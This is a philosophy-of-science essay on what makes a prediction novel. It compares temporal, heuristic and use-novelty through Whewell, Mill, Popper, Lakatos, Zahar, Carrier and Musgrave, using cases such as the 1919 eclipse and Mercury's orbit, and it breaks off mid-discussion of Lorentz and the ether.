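# What makes a prediction novel: temporal novelty, heuristic novelty and use-novelty

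## What is a novel prediction, and why do philosophers disagree about it?

A novel prediction is, roughly, a consequence of a theory that the theory's author did not know about, or did not rely on, when developing it. Many philosophers hold that such a consequence, if confirmed by observation, supports the theory more strongly than a fact the author fitted the theory to. Others think the order of events is irrelevant to how strongly a fact supports a theory. Those who value novel predictions also disagree about whether a fact qualifies because nobody knew it, because the author was not trying to explain it, or because the author did not use it to build the theory.

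In *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), the philosopher Eric Christian Barnes introduces the subject by imagining an heir to a small fortune choosing between two investment advisers. Each adviser has a theory of the forces that move investment prices, and each theory accounts in detail for prices over the past five years. The first adviser correctly predicted those prices before the five years began, while the second gave her account afterwards. Both accounts fit the same data, yet many people would hire the first adviser without much thought.

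The client would naturally suspect that the second adviser built her account to match the price record. If she did, it would have matched whether or not she understood markets, whereas the first adviser's account had no such guarantee. But suppose both advisers offer the same theory, word for word. Does the client have more reason to believe it when it comes from him than when it comes from her? Both "yes" and "no" sound right, and much of the philosophical difficulty comes from this conflict.

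### The basic terms

A theory here is a set of general claims about how part of the world works, from which people can derive what they should observe in particular cases. A fact gives a theory evidential support when it makes the theory more worthy of belief. Support comes in degrees and usually falls well short of proof. Bayesian philosophers, who measure belief by probability, write the condition for support as P(h | e) > P(h), meaning that the hypothesis h is more probable given the evidence e than without it.

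In everyday speech, "prediction" means foretelling, but scientists often use the word for anything that follows from a theory, so an astronomer can "predict" an eclipse that happened two thousand years ago. In this debate the word has a narrower sense and is always contrasted with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a fact already known. A theory predicts a fact in this sense when the fact follows from the theory and is novel, and philosophers disagree about what makes a fact novel.

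Some accommodations look obviously bad. Barnes takes the claim that all bread is nourishing and supposes that the bread from one region of France turns out to be poisonous. A defender amends the claim to exclude bread from that region. The amended claim fits every known case but is unconvincing. A real example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies were supposed to give off, had to explain why some things gain weight when they burn. A few of them, including the chemist Gren, proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, so a body gets heavier when it loses phlogiston. Philosophers call a change like this ad hoc, meaning that someone made it only to rescue a theory from an awkward fact. Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher best known for defending prediction, used a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia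 of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called a conjecture ad hoc only if its author introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody could test it independently of that difficulty.

Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version:

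P(T | E & not-O) > P(T | E & O)

Here T is the theory, E is the evidence, and O is the statement that E was used in making T. The theory and the evidence are the same on both sides, and only the history differs. Actual cases rarely allow this comparison. Nobody can check how well phlogiston chemistry would have done if it had predicted the weight gain, because it never did, and there are several ways to imagine a version that would have. So the many striking examples from the history of science support predictivism less than they seem to.

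Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, illustrate the same intuition with a case of cheating. One scientist makes a prediction, tests it and succeeds. Another collects evidence and alters her theory to accommodate it. A third secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, then publicly announces that her theory predicts this result, which she then obtains again. Almost everyone thinks the third scientist has done something wrong. If predictivism is right, she has claimed more support for her theory than it has, but if it is wrong, she has lied only about when she gathered the evidence, which doesn't matter for assessing the theory.

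### Whewell against Mill

The argument about prediction grew out of an older one about whether scientists may postulate things they cannot see. Newton repudiated hypotheses in the *Principia* (1687), and many of his successors would accept only what they could deduce from observation. In 1749, however, David Hartley proposed that a subtle fluid fills the brain and nerves and carries vibrations through them. He used the fluid to explain sleep, memory, taste, paralysis and much else, and argued that so many explanations amounted to indirect evidence for it. According to Barnes, his critics replied that, with enough adjustments, anyone could make the same argument for Ptolemy's astronomy or Descartes's physics.

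Hypotheses recovered some of their standing after 1819, when the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered an essay on the wave theory of light for a prize. One of the judges, Poisson, showed that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. Another physicist, Arago, did the experiment and found the spot, though how far it won physicists over is disputed. Light waves were no easier to observe than Hartley's fluid, but the wave hypothesis had predicted an effect that nobody had built into it. John Herschel and William Whewell concluded that a hypothesis about unseen things could be legitimate if it led to successes like that.

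In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840, revised 1847), Whewell wrote that a hypothesis should do more than explain what its author has already seen. It ought to "foretel phenomena which have not been observed", at least phenomena of the same kind. He did not treat such success as a guarantee of truth. Astronomers using epicycles, the old system of circles moving on circles around the earth, had predicted eclipses correctly. Whewell took this to show that their hypothesis was valuable and to a great extent true, even though it was wrong about how the heavens are built.

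Whewell reserved certainty for hypotheses that passed a stronger test, which he called the consilience of inductions, in which a hypothesis explains facts of a different kind from those its author had in view when framing it. His main example was Newton's theory of universal gravitation. Astronomers had inferred gravitation from the way the sun and planets disturb one another's motions and the moon's, but it also accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the earth's axis. Whewell knew of no case in the history of science in which a hypothesis had passed this test and later proved false. Precession is an odd example for an advocate of prediction, because astronomers had known about it since antiquity. But Whewell was struck that the explanation came unsought, and Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), credits him with partly anticipating a definition of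 novelty that appeared in 1973.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill wrote that fulfilled predictions are well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" (softened to "the uninformed" by the seventh edition, in 1868), and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them. His example was the ether, the elastic fluid whose vibrations were supposed to be light. If the laws of light agree with the laws of such vibrations in nearly every respect that anyone has examined, he argued, it is no surprise if they agree in one more. Twenty such agreements would show that light and vibrating fluids obey partly the same laws, but not that the fluid exists. Mill pointed out that gravity, illumination and radiated heat all weaken with the square of the distance, yet nobody infers that one mechanism produces all three.

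Whewell answered in 1849 with a comparison. If someone copies a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered, and guesses those letters correctly, he argued, that person has surely understood the inscription. Mill replied that a reading which makes sense of all the visible letters already has a strong presumption in its favour, and that a correct guess at the rest adds little. Even a mistaken reading that fit all the visible letters would probably fit the few hidden ones too, for instance if the carver had deliberately given the text two meanings.

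Mill's reply explicitly assumes that the fit with the visible letters is already too good to be chance. If it is, he seems to be right that six more letters change little. But the complaint against Hartley had been that an author who keeps adjusting can get a good fit with the visible letters whatever the inscription means. The covered letters are then the first real test, and guessing them correctly matters a great deal. So Mill and Whewell were partly arguing about different cases. Mill also pointed out an inconsistency in Whewell's position. Whewell said he knew of no case in which two conflicting hypotheses had accounted equally well for a large and complicated body of facts, but he had himself described how Descartes's followers modified their theory of vortices, step by step, until it agreed with Newton's results.

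Later physics favored Mill's view of the ether, since physicists abandoned it in the early twentieth century but kept the mathematics of waves. General relativity has since replaced Newton's theory of gravitation, Whewell's leading example, but Newton's theory is still so accurate for most purposes that Whewell could fairly have continued to claim a large portion of truth for it.

### Why the disagreement has lasted

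Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, lists Charles Sanders Peirce and Ronald Giere among those who followed Whewell, and Paul Horwich and Colin Howson among those who followed Mill. The economist John Maynard Keynes also followed Mill, calling the peculiar virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

Opponents of predictivism chiefly object that it makes the theorist's biography relevant to assessing evidence. To judge how well a fact supports a theory, a scientist would have to find out what the theory's author knew and intended, which published papers often leave out. Historians may find this in letters and notebooks decades later, long after scientists had to choose between theories. Barnes calls the view that such facts matter "biographicalism", and many philosophers reject predictivism because it entails this view. They argue that how well a theory agrees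 with the evidence depends on the theory's content and the evidence, neither of which changes with the author's state of mind.

Syrjänen adds a second difficulty, that predictivism makes ignorance look like an advantage. If predictivism is true, a theorist who does not know of a result, and whose theory then yields it, has a better-supported theory than a colleague who knew the result and took it into account. Yet people should, on a widely held principle of reasoning, use all the evidence they have.

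The cases of the advisers, the French bread, and phlogiston with its negative weight count against this. Barnes calls predictivism a paradox in the strict sense, a claim that seems as if it must be true and also as if it cannot be. Since the 1970s, philosophers working on the problem have often tried to ease the paradox by defining "novel" more carefully. They hope to find a definition that identifies what is wrong in the bread and phlogiston cases without making support depend on incidental facts about the theorist's life.

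### Three definitions of novelty

Three definitions have drawn most of the attention.

- A fact has temporal novelty if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory; this was the standard of Popper and, at first, of his colleague Imre Lakatos.
- A fact has heuristic novelty if it lay outside the problem situation that governed the theory's construction, that is, outside the puzzles, known facts and assumptions the theorist was working on; Elie Zahar proposed this in 1973.
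- A fact has use-novelty if the theorist did not use it in building the theory, which is the condition John Worrall defended.

(Alan Musgrave suggested another in 1974, on which a fact is novel if no rival theory explains it. Barnes sets this aside as making predictivism trivially true, since everyone agrees that a fact favours a theory more when its competitors cannot account for it.)

The definitions can give different answers about the same fact. Suppose shipping shares slumped during the advisers' five years, and one adviser's theory entails that slump. Whether the slump counts as novel depends on whether she knew about it or used it when she was building the theory.

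| How the slump stood to the adviser | Temporal novelty | Heuristic novelty | Use-novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown: it had not happened yet | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Known, but she was working on something else and did not use it | Not novel | Novel | Novel |
| Known, and part of what she set out to explain, but she built the theory from other facts | Not novel | Not novel | Novel |
| Known, and she adjusted the theory until it gave the slump | Not novel | Not novel | Not novel |

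Everyone agrees about the last row, and almost everyone agrees about the first. The exception is an odd case that Carrier takes from Campbell and Vinci. A theorist may modify a theory so that it gives a different explanation of something that a rival theory predicts and nobody has yet detected. For example, an adviser could read a competitor's forecast of the slump and design her own theory to predict it too. The slump would be new when it arrived, even though she had built her theory around it.

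Philosophers disagree mainly about the two middle rows, which include many of the best-known cases in the history of science. Scientists usually know many facts that they are not trying to explain. They also sometimes set out to explain a fact and then derive it without using it at any step.

"Heuristic novelty" has two meanings in the literature. Zahar defined it by the problem situation, but in the same paper he illustrated it with Einstein's explanation of a known irregularity in the orbit of Mercury, because Einstein had not used the irregularity in constructing his theory. Michael Gardner pointed out in 1982 that these are separate ideas and named them problem-novelty and use-novelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later writers nevertheless attached the word "heuristic" to use-novelty. Barnes, for example, credits Zahar with the view that a fact is novel if nobody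 built the theory to fit it, and Douglas and Magnus treat "heuristic or use-novelty" as one concept. From here on, "heuristic novelty" has the meaning of Zahar's 1973 definition, which is Gardner's problem-novelty, and "use-novelty" means that the theorist did not use the fact. The merged usage would leave no separate place for the third row of the table, since a fact that a theorist was trying to explain but did not use would count as heuristically novel.

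## Must the fact have been unknown when the prediction was made?

Popper thought the fact had to be unknown when the prediction was made. He was a student in 1919 when astronomers announced that starlight bends as it passes the sun, as Einstein had predicted. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traced much of his philosophy of science to the following winter, when he tried to work out why this success impressed him while the apparent successes of some other theories did not.

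### Bending starlight

According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, a heavy body attracts light as well as matter. A star whose light just grazes the sun should therefore appear slightly further from the sun than it otherwise would. The predicted shift is 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), about the width of a small coin seen from two kilometres away.

The sun's glare normally hides stars that appear close to it, but during a total eclipse astronomers can photograph them. They then photograph the same stars at night, when the sun is in another part of the sky, and compare the distances between the stars on the two plates. In 1919 one British expedition did this at Sobral in northern Brazil and another on the island of Principe in the Gulf of Guinea. Both results favoured Einstein.

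Popper compared this with the psychological theories then fashionable in Vienna. A follower of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, could say that a man who commits a crime needed to prove to himself that he dared to do it, and could say the same of a man who rescues a child. Popper could not think of any behaviour that would count against such a theory, whereas Einstein's theory would have been in doubt if the stars' apparent positions had not shifted.

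The trouble might not have been immediate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another set of results from Sobral that seemed to contradict the theory. The astronomers discarded these results because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Popper conceded that the instruments of the time could not settle the matter with complete certainty, but he cared mainly that a refutation was possible.

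### Unknown and unexpected

Popper drew from this case the rule that "confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions". He called a prediction risky if people who had never heard of the theory would have expected something incompatible with the theory. Strictly, this rule concerns what people expected and doesn't require the predicted fact to have been unknown. Popper added that requirement in a later chapter, where he said a new theory must predict phenomena that nobody had yet observed.

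The two demands are easy to confuse because the bending of starlight met both. Other consequences of general relativity met only one, or neither.

| Consequence of general relativity | Unknown when Einstein proposed the theory? | Unexpected without the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight at the sun's edge shifts by 1.75 arcseconds | Yes | Yes |
| The 1919 eclipse occurs on the forecast date | Yes, it had not happened yet | No, Newton's theory gives the same date |
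| Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows | No | Yes |
| The direction of the earth's axis slowly drifts (the precession of the equinoxes) | No | No, Newton's theory gives the same drift |

The 1919 eclipse occurred when expected, but this did not improve anyone's opinion of Einstein's theory. Predicting a future event therefore does little by itself to support a theory, and much of what impressed Popper must have been the surprise.

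Surprise depends on what else people believe, even in the model case, which Popper admitted in a footnote that he had oversimplified. If light consists of particles that behave like tiny projectiles, classical physics also implies that the sun will bend it, by about half of Einstein's figure. A physicist who held this view would have expected a shift of about 0.87 arcseconds and been surprised only by the amount of bending. The astronomers therefore had to distinguish Einstein's 1.75 arcseconds from 0.87 as well as from zero.

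Popper also praised predictions that were surprising in two different ways. Einstein's prediction contradicted an existing belief, since most physicists before him would have expected starlight to travel straight past the sun. Popper gave equal praise to Paul Dirac's prediction that every elementary particle has an anti-particle, which he described as the kind of thing nobody had thought of before. That prediction contradicted no existing belief, or at least no definite one.

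Popper valued surprise because he thought we learn much only from severe tests. Scientists test a theory severely by looking for a failure where their existing knowledge makes it most likely. If the theory passes, the result becomes part of that knowledge, so they no longer expect a failure there and the same test is less severe the next time. He called this "something like a law of diminishing returns from repeated tests".

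A theory must do more than make a surprising prediction, since anyone can attach a wild forecast to a bad theory. Popper therefore required that some of the new predictions succeed. That excludes most such theories, but not those whose added predictions happen to come true. Suppose a defender of phlogiston had added to his chemistry the claim that an undiscovered planet lies beyond Saturn, and astronomers had then found one. The planet would have been unknown and unexpected, but its discovery would not have been evidence for or against phlogiston. A novel fact has to follow from the part of the theory that is in question.

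Popper did not think that any of this made a theory probable. He accepted David Hume's argument that past observations cannot justify general conclusions, and held that a theory that survives severe tests deserves only tentative acceptance. He was a predictivist in a loose sense, because he ranked predictions above accommodations but denied that either gives a theory the positive support that most later writers have in mind.

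### Lakatos and the demand for new facts

Lakatos (1968) doubted that scientists abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he imagined a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian astronomer keeps the theory and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling the visible one off course, then works out where it must be. If telescopes don't find it, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions its instruments.

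Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, even though it might look like the evasion that Popper complained of in Adler's followers, because each excuse leads to something new that people can look for. He proposed judging whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core, here Newton's mechanics and law of gravitation, which its supporters decide not to give up. When something goes wrong, they instead adjust the "protective belt" of other assumptions around the core, such as assumptions about the number of planets or how telescopes work.

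In Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), a series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. If a series fails on either count, it is degenerating. A fact is novel in this sense if the earlier theory made it improbable or ruled it out. Lakatos's "predictions" include statements about the past. He also held that an explanation of an awkward fact is scientific only if it also predicts a new fact. For example, a hidden planet would explain a visible planet's wandering only if astronomers could also use the hypothesis to predict something else, such as where to point a telescope to see the hidden planet.

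Taken strictly, this requirement excludes much of what Lakatos wanted to include. In the 1968 paper he listed observations that became decisive only long after scientists had made them. Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, had been known for nearly a century before physicists counted it as a success for the atomic theory. He made a similar claim about the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light, which he thought counted against the older physics only once Einstein's programme was well ahead.

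Lakatos therefore weakened the requirement. According to Carrier, he allowed an old fact to count as novel if a programme explained it in a new way. Zahar objected in 1973 that nearly every fact would then qualify. A new theory changes the meaning of its central terms, so almost any familiar fact restated in those terms has, in a sense, a new explanation. An apple's fall would count as a new fact once it was described as motion along a path in curved spacetime. Noretta Koertge, another critic, had already advised Lakatos to simply say so if he wanted to give a theory credit for a known result.

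Zahar's objection seems right. Lakatos wanted to credit Newton for deriving Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and Niels Bohr for deriving the known pattern of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. But a rule loose enough to include these derivations also includes phlogiston's negative weight, which was a new explanation of a known fact.

### Unknown to whom?

Those who keep to the strict requirement must still say who must have been unaware of the fact. In the simplest version, the fact must have been unknown to science as a whole, so anything already published when the theory was proposed does not count. In *Predicting novel facts* (1982), Gardner proposed instead that a fact is novel for a theory if the person who constructed the theory did not know of it at the time.

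The two versions classify some cases differently. Suppose an astronomer had measured the bending of starlight in 1912 and published the result in a journal that Einstein never saw. The fact would have been known, in some sense, but Einstein could not have fitted his theory to it. Douglas and Magnus's cheat fitted her theory to results she had gathered in secret. Nobody else knew them, so they are novel on the public version, though she plainly accommodated them. If ignorance matters because people cannot fit a theory to a fact they do not know, Gardner's version is better in both cases.

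Gardner thought that what mattered was whether the theorist had used the fact to construct the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* imply when they class him as a strong predictivist about facts the theorist did not use. He settled for the theorist's ignorance of the fact as the best available sign that she had not used it. His reason was roughly that when a theorist already knew a result, it may be impossible to tell whether she shaped the theory to suit it, and she may have done so without noticing.

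Carrier replied that other scientists would usually have to take the theorist's word for what she knew. Gardner had anticipated this, and argued that professional ethics forbid scientists to pretend they didn't know a fact, just as they forbid faking data. Carrier found the comparison misleading, because colleagues who suspect faked data can repeat the experiment but have no way to check what the theorist knew.

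Historians can sometimes use a letter or a footnote to prove that a theorist knew of a result. But a claim of novelty requires proof that the theorist did not know of it, which is much harder. Often the only convincing way to prove this is to show that nobody knew of the result. So in practice, applying Gardner's version tends to mean applying the public one.

### Unknown when?

The bending of starlight does not help decide which date counts as the time of the prediction, because Einstein had conceived, published and defended general relativity before anyone took the 1919 photographs. The choice of date would matter if a physicist guessed an equation in January, learned in March of a result that the equation yields, and published in June.

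Suppose a scientist writes down twenty equations in January and throws away the nineteen that a new result contradicts in March. If novelty depends on the date of the first idea, the result is novel, which seems fair because she cannot have had it in mind in January. But the surviving equation was bound to agree with the result, even though she never adjusted it, because she would have discarded it otherwise.

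Popper wrote of evidence unknown when the theory was "first proposed", which suggests that novelty depends on the date of publication. That date is easy to look up, but it can depend on things unrelated to the theory. According to Lakatos, Newton delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade, partly because he had mathematical difficulty treating the sun and planets as solid balls instead of points. Lakatos also reports that Bohr would have held back his theory of the atom if Ernest Rutherford had not encouraged him to publish an early version that was obviously false. Had Rutherford been less encouraging, any fact discovered during the delay would have lost its novelty, but it is hard to believe that Bohr's theory would then have had less support.

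Barnes proposed a third answer, that novelty depends on someone's grounds for endorsing the theory. In his sense, people endorse a theory when they publicly state a probability for it that is at least as high as their listener's, and high enough that they will gain credibility if the theory's predictions succeed. A fact is novel for the endorser if that stated confidence does not rest on having observed the fact. The March result is novel for the physicist if she was already prepared to defend her equation in January on other grounds, regardless of when she published, but not if she thought little of the equation until March.

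This handles the twenty guesses well, since she would hardly have endorsed all of them. It also makes novelty a matter of degree, because people endorse theories more or less firmly. But Barnes has nearly abandoned the temporal criterion, since on his definition a fact may be common knowledge and still be novel, provided the endorser's confidence came from something other than that fact.

### What counts as one fact?

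A result must be more than unknown beforehand to count as novel. Otherwise, supporters of a theory could collect novel facts without limit by repeating an old experiment, since the result of each measurement is unknown until someone makes it. Lakatos ruled this out using the example of someone who knows that swan A is white and proposes that all swans are white. This person will correctly predict that swan B is white, but Lakatos did not regard the colour of swan B as a new fact. Popper's law of diminishing returns has a similar effect. Neither said how different a fact must be from the old ones to count as new.

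Carrier tried to supply a rule. For his purposes, a fact is a lawlike relation between two observable or measurable quantities, together with the assumption that nothing else relevant is changing. A single event is never a fact in this sense. Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, is one fact, however many times people check it.

His clearest illustration is Evangelista Torricelli's seventeenth-century proposal that we live at the bottom of a sea of air, whose weight pushes on everything below. This explained why suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten metres. It also implied that a heavier liquid would rise less, in proportion to its specific weight, and Torricelli confirmed this with mercury. A further implication was that the column of liquid would be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. An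 experiment on the Puy de Dôme, instigated by Blaise Pascal, confirmed this. Carrier counts these as three facts. Testing another liquid or another mountain would make one of them more secure but would not add a fourth.

Counting is trickier than this suggests. The ideal gas law, pV = RT, links pressure, volume and temperature, and Carrier says that it contains three facts, one for each pair of quantities. He also says that a relation which follows logically from others must not count separately. By that rule there are only two. Boyle's law says that pV depends on temperature alone, so pV = g(T) for some function g. The proportionality of pressure to temperature at fixed volume says that p = T·h(V) for some function h. Together these give

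g(T)/T = V·h(V)

The left side depends only on temperature and the right side only on volume, so both must equal a constant, R. The whole gas law follows, including the relation between volume and temperature. The mistake is small, but correcting it changes the result of applying Carrier's rule to one of his own examples.

He also applied the rule to a dispute about the ether. If light travels at a fixed speed through a stationary ether while the earth moves through it, a beam sent out and back along the line of the earth's motion should take longer than a beam sent the same distance at right angles. Starting in 1881, and later with Edward Morley, Michelson looked for this difference using an instrument with two perpendicular arms of equal length, but he did not find it. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion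 exactly enough to cancel the expected difference, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is their speed through the ether and c is the speed of light.

Many people have called Lorentz's proposal ad hoc. But it has a further consequence. If the arms have lengths l₁ and l₂ when at rest in the ether, Lorentz's theory gives a difference in travel time of

Δt = 2(l₁ − l₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

With equal arms this is zero, as Michelson found. With unequal arms it is not zero and should vary with the earth's speed through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike tested for this variation in 1932 and again found no effect.

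Philosophers have disagreed about whether their experiment tested something new or repeated Michelson's. Adolf Grünbaum held that it was different in kind, so a positive result would have given Lorentz independent support. Jarrett Leplin replied that no general principle could decide such questions, but Carrier thought he had one. The formula relates the time difference both to the earth's speed and to the difference between the arms. These are two relations, and therefore two facts. So Lorentz's proposal could be tested independently, and it failed because the evidence went against it, not because it was ad hoc. Carrier nevertheless classed the two experiments as the same kind, because both test the same formula, and described Michelson's as a poor test of it, limited to the special case of equal arms.

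The verdict on Lorentz is persuasive, but the verdict on the experiments fits badly with Carrier's definition of a fact. The arms of Michelson's interferometer were equal in length, so his experiment could not reveal how the time difference depends on the difference in arm length. If that relation is a separate fact, an experiment that could reveal it ought to count as a different kind, as Grünbaum said.

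Mario Alai argued in 2014 that a predicted fact is novel only if it differs in kind from the facts the theorist used in building the theory, and he allowed that facts differ in kind by degrees. He also required the fact to be improbable beforehand, much as Popper did. The difference-in-kind condition is vaguer than Carrier's rule but probably more useful, because it doesn't involve counting facts, so no one has to decide where one fact ends and the next begins. A second measurement of starlight at another eclipse would count for a little, and a successful prediction about the orbits of two distant stars around each other would count for much more.

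### Musgrave's rival-theory criterion

These problems all come from trying to specify what people did not know. Musgrave proposed dropping the requirement that the fact be unknown and keeping only the requirement that it be surprising. In *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974), he argued that a fact supports a theory if the theory yields it and the best available rival does not, either because the rival contradicts the fact or because it does not address it. On this view, it does not matter when anyone discovered the fact or whether the theorist designed the theory to explain it.

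Under Musgrave's criterion, Einstein gets credit for predicting Mercury's orbit as well as the bending of starlight, since Newton's theory gets both wrong. He gets none for the date of the eclipse, which Newton's theory also predicts correctly. The criterion also avoids what most people disliked about rival definitions, their reliance on the theorist's biography.

Carrier reports and accepts an early objection by Worrall to Musgrave's view. Suppose two competing theories both fail to explain some fact, and the supporters of one quickly add a clause stating that the fact occurs. Their patched theory now yields the fact and its rival does not, so on Musgrave's view the fact supports it. Worse, no later version of the rival can gain support from the same fact, however well it explains it, because the patched theory already yields it. Carrier proposed giving a theory credit for explaining a fact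 only if the same hypothesis also explains a second, independent fact that the rival cannot.

Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, added an objection based on the precession of the equinoxes. Newton's theory and general relativity both imply this drift without special adjustments. On Musgrave's criterion, it therefore gives no support to general relativity, simply because another theory also gets it right. Stranger still, the criterion implies that precession supported Newton's theory in 1900, when the best rival could not explain it, but stopped supporting the theory once Einstein's existed, although neither Newton's theory nor the heavens had changed.

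Musgrave could reply that the relevant rival is the one that existed when the theory first appeared. Precession would then permanently support Newton's theory, because its early rivals were weak, but would not support Einstein's, because its rival was Newton's. Precession would therefore be a reason to prefer Newton's theory to Einstein's, which is absurd when both explain it equally well.

Worrall argues that Musgrave confused support with extra support. Precession supports both theories, so it does not help in choosing between them. Worrall seems correct, but Musgrave's rule is still sensible for a narrower purpose. Scientists choosing between two theories should look for facts that one yields and the other does not. They cannot use this rule to judge how much reason they have to believe the theory they choose.

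### Should the date matter at all?

The commonest complaint against temporal novelty is that it excludes too much. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades, so on this criterion it could not support general relativity, and yet most physicists and philosophers think that it did. Kepler's laws could not support Newton's theory, and the hydrogen spectrum could not support Bohr's. (A simple Bayesian calculation also gives known facts no weight, which Bayesians regard as a problem for their own theory.)

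Musgrave also complained that nobody had given a convincing reason for treating dates as important. Suppose astronomers had measured the bending of starlight in 1905 and been puzzled by it, and nobody had noticed anything odd about Mercury's orbit until 1920. General relativity would have been the same theory and would have agreed with the same two facts. But on the temporal criterion, Mercury's orbit would now support it and the starlight would not, only because of when telescopes and eclipse weather happened to allow each observation.

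Popper answered a version of this objection from Keynes, who thought it a historical accident whether people learn of a fact before or after someone proposes the theory. Popper replied that the order is often not accidental, because people use theories to decide where to look. Nobody would have carried cameras to Principe to measure the positions of a few stars without a theory that made those positions interesting. He argued that science grows through new questions, and that because this growth takes place in time, it is reasonable to consider dates when assessing theories.

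This explains well why scientists value theories that lead to new discoveries, but it doesn't show that a fact supports a theory more strongly if it was discovered after the theory was proposed. A theory that leads people to look in new places is fruitful, and that may have been all Popper wanted, since he cared about the growth of knowledge and did not seek probable theories. Keynes was asking how much reason the evidence gives us to believe the theory, and Popper did not really answer that question.

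A better defence of the requirement is that a theorist cannot have adjusted her theory to fit a fact that nobody knew when she proposed it. Other people can usually confirm this from publication dates, without access to her notebooks. On this view, ignorance of the fact matters only because it rules out such adjustment.

The guarantee fails, as Campbell and Vinci found, when a theorist copies a rival's untested prediction. Suppose that in 1917 a defender of Newton had read Einstein's figure of 1.75 arcseconds and added a new force to classical physics to get the same number. When the astronomers reported in 1919, he too could have claimed a successful prediction of an unknown fact. Worrall mentions a real repair of this kind, in which Robert Dicke and others eventually produced a version of classical physics that gives Mercury's motion correctly, though they already knew what that motion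 was.

Requiring a prediction to be surprising solves this problem. By 1917 anyone who took Einstein seriously would have expected 1.75 arcseconds, so the imitator's prediction was not risky in the way Einstein's had been. Musgrave's criterion gives the same result, since the best rival to the repaired theory already predicted that figure.

Cases like the imitator's must be rare, because a theorist seldom has a rival's prediction to copy. Temporal novelty is therefore fairly reliable evidence that nobody fitted the theory to the fact. Its absence is much weaker evidence of fitting, because theorists know thousands of facts that they never try to accommodate, and the date of a discovery doesn't show which facts they had in mind.

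## Must the fact lie outside the problem the theory was built to solve?

Zahar thought novelty depended on what a theorist was trying to explain. In his 1973 paper, he asked why Einstein's research programme had replaced Lorentz's. To answer in Lakatos's terms, he needed to know which facts count in a programme's favour. He found both of Lakatos's answers unsatisfactory. Under the strict one, Einstein got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, while under the loose one, almost any familiar fact counted if it was restated in new terms.

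As Carrier reconstructs the argument, Zahar began with why people distrust accommodation. Nobody is impressed when a theory yields a fact it was designed to yield, and the reason is the design, not when the fact was discovered. Zahar therefore proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it lay outside "the problem-situation which governed the construction of the hypothesis".

Facts that nobody knew still qualify, with rare exceptions such as the copied prediction, because people cannot set out to explain something they have never heard of. Many familiar facts now qualify too. However, to apply this criterion, someone has to find out what the theorist was working on, and two people who reach the same theory by different routes may end up with different evidence for it.

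### Three senses of "ad hoc"

In the same paper, Zahar separated three complaints people make when they call a change to a theory ad hoc. Mercury's orbit can illustrate all three. It is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point nearest the sun, moves slowly round the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, but observations show about 43 more, which Newton's theory does not explain. An astronomer who wanted to save Newton's theory could have tried several repairs. Zahar's definitions, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classify them as follows.

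- A change is ad hoc₁ if it adds no new consequences that anyone could test. The astronomer might declare that Newton's theory holds for everything except Mercury, whose perihelion moves an extra 43 arcseconds per century.
- A change is ad hoc₂ if nobody has confirmed any of its new consequences, either because nobody has tested them or because the tests went against it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed the discrepancy on unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. According to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*, he was convinced that an amateur named Lescarbault had actually seen a planet there, and he got Lescarbault the Légion d'honneur in 1860. The planet even had a name, Vulcan, but it does not exist.
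- A change is ad hoc₃ if it alters the programme's auxiliary assumptions in a way that goes against the spirit of its heuristic, meaning its guidance on how to tackle new problems. Newtonians dealt with a wandering planet by looking for a body whose gravity could be pulling it. An astronomer who gave Mercury a small extra push, with no body to supply it, would have given up on that method.

A change can be ad hoc₃ without being ad hoc₁ or ad hoc₂. Suppose the astronomer's push acted on every planet near the sun, which implied a tiny shift in the orbit of Venus that observers then found. The push would be testable and confirmed, but it still wouldn't fit the way Newtonians worked. This complaint is also the hardest to judge, because a programme's "spirit" is not written down and its supporters may disagree about what it allows.

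### Lorentz, Einstein and the ether

Zahar's main case was the Michelson-Morley experiment. If an instrument with arms of length L moves through the ether at speed v, light's round trips along the line of motion and across it should take

t(along) = (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

t(across) = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

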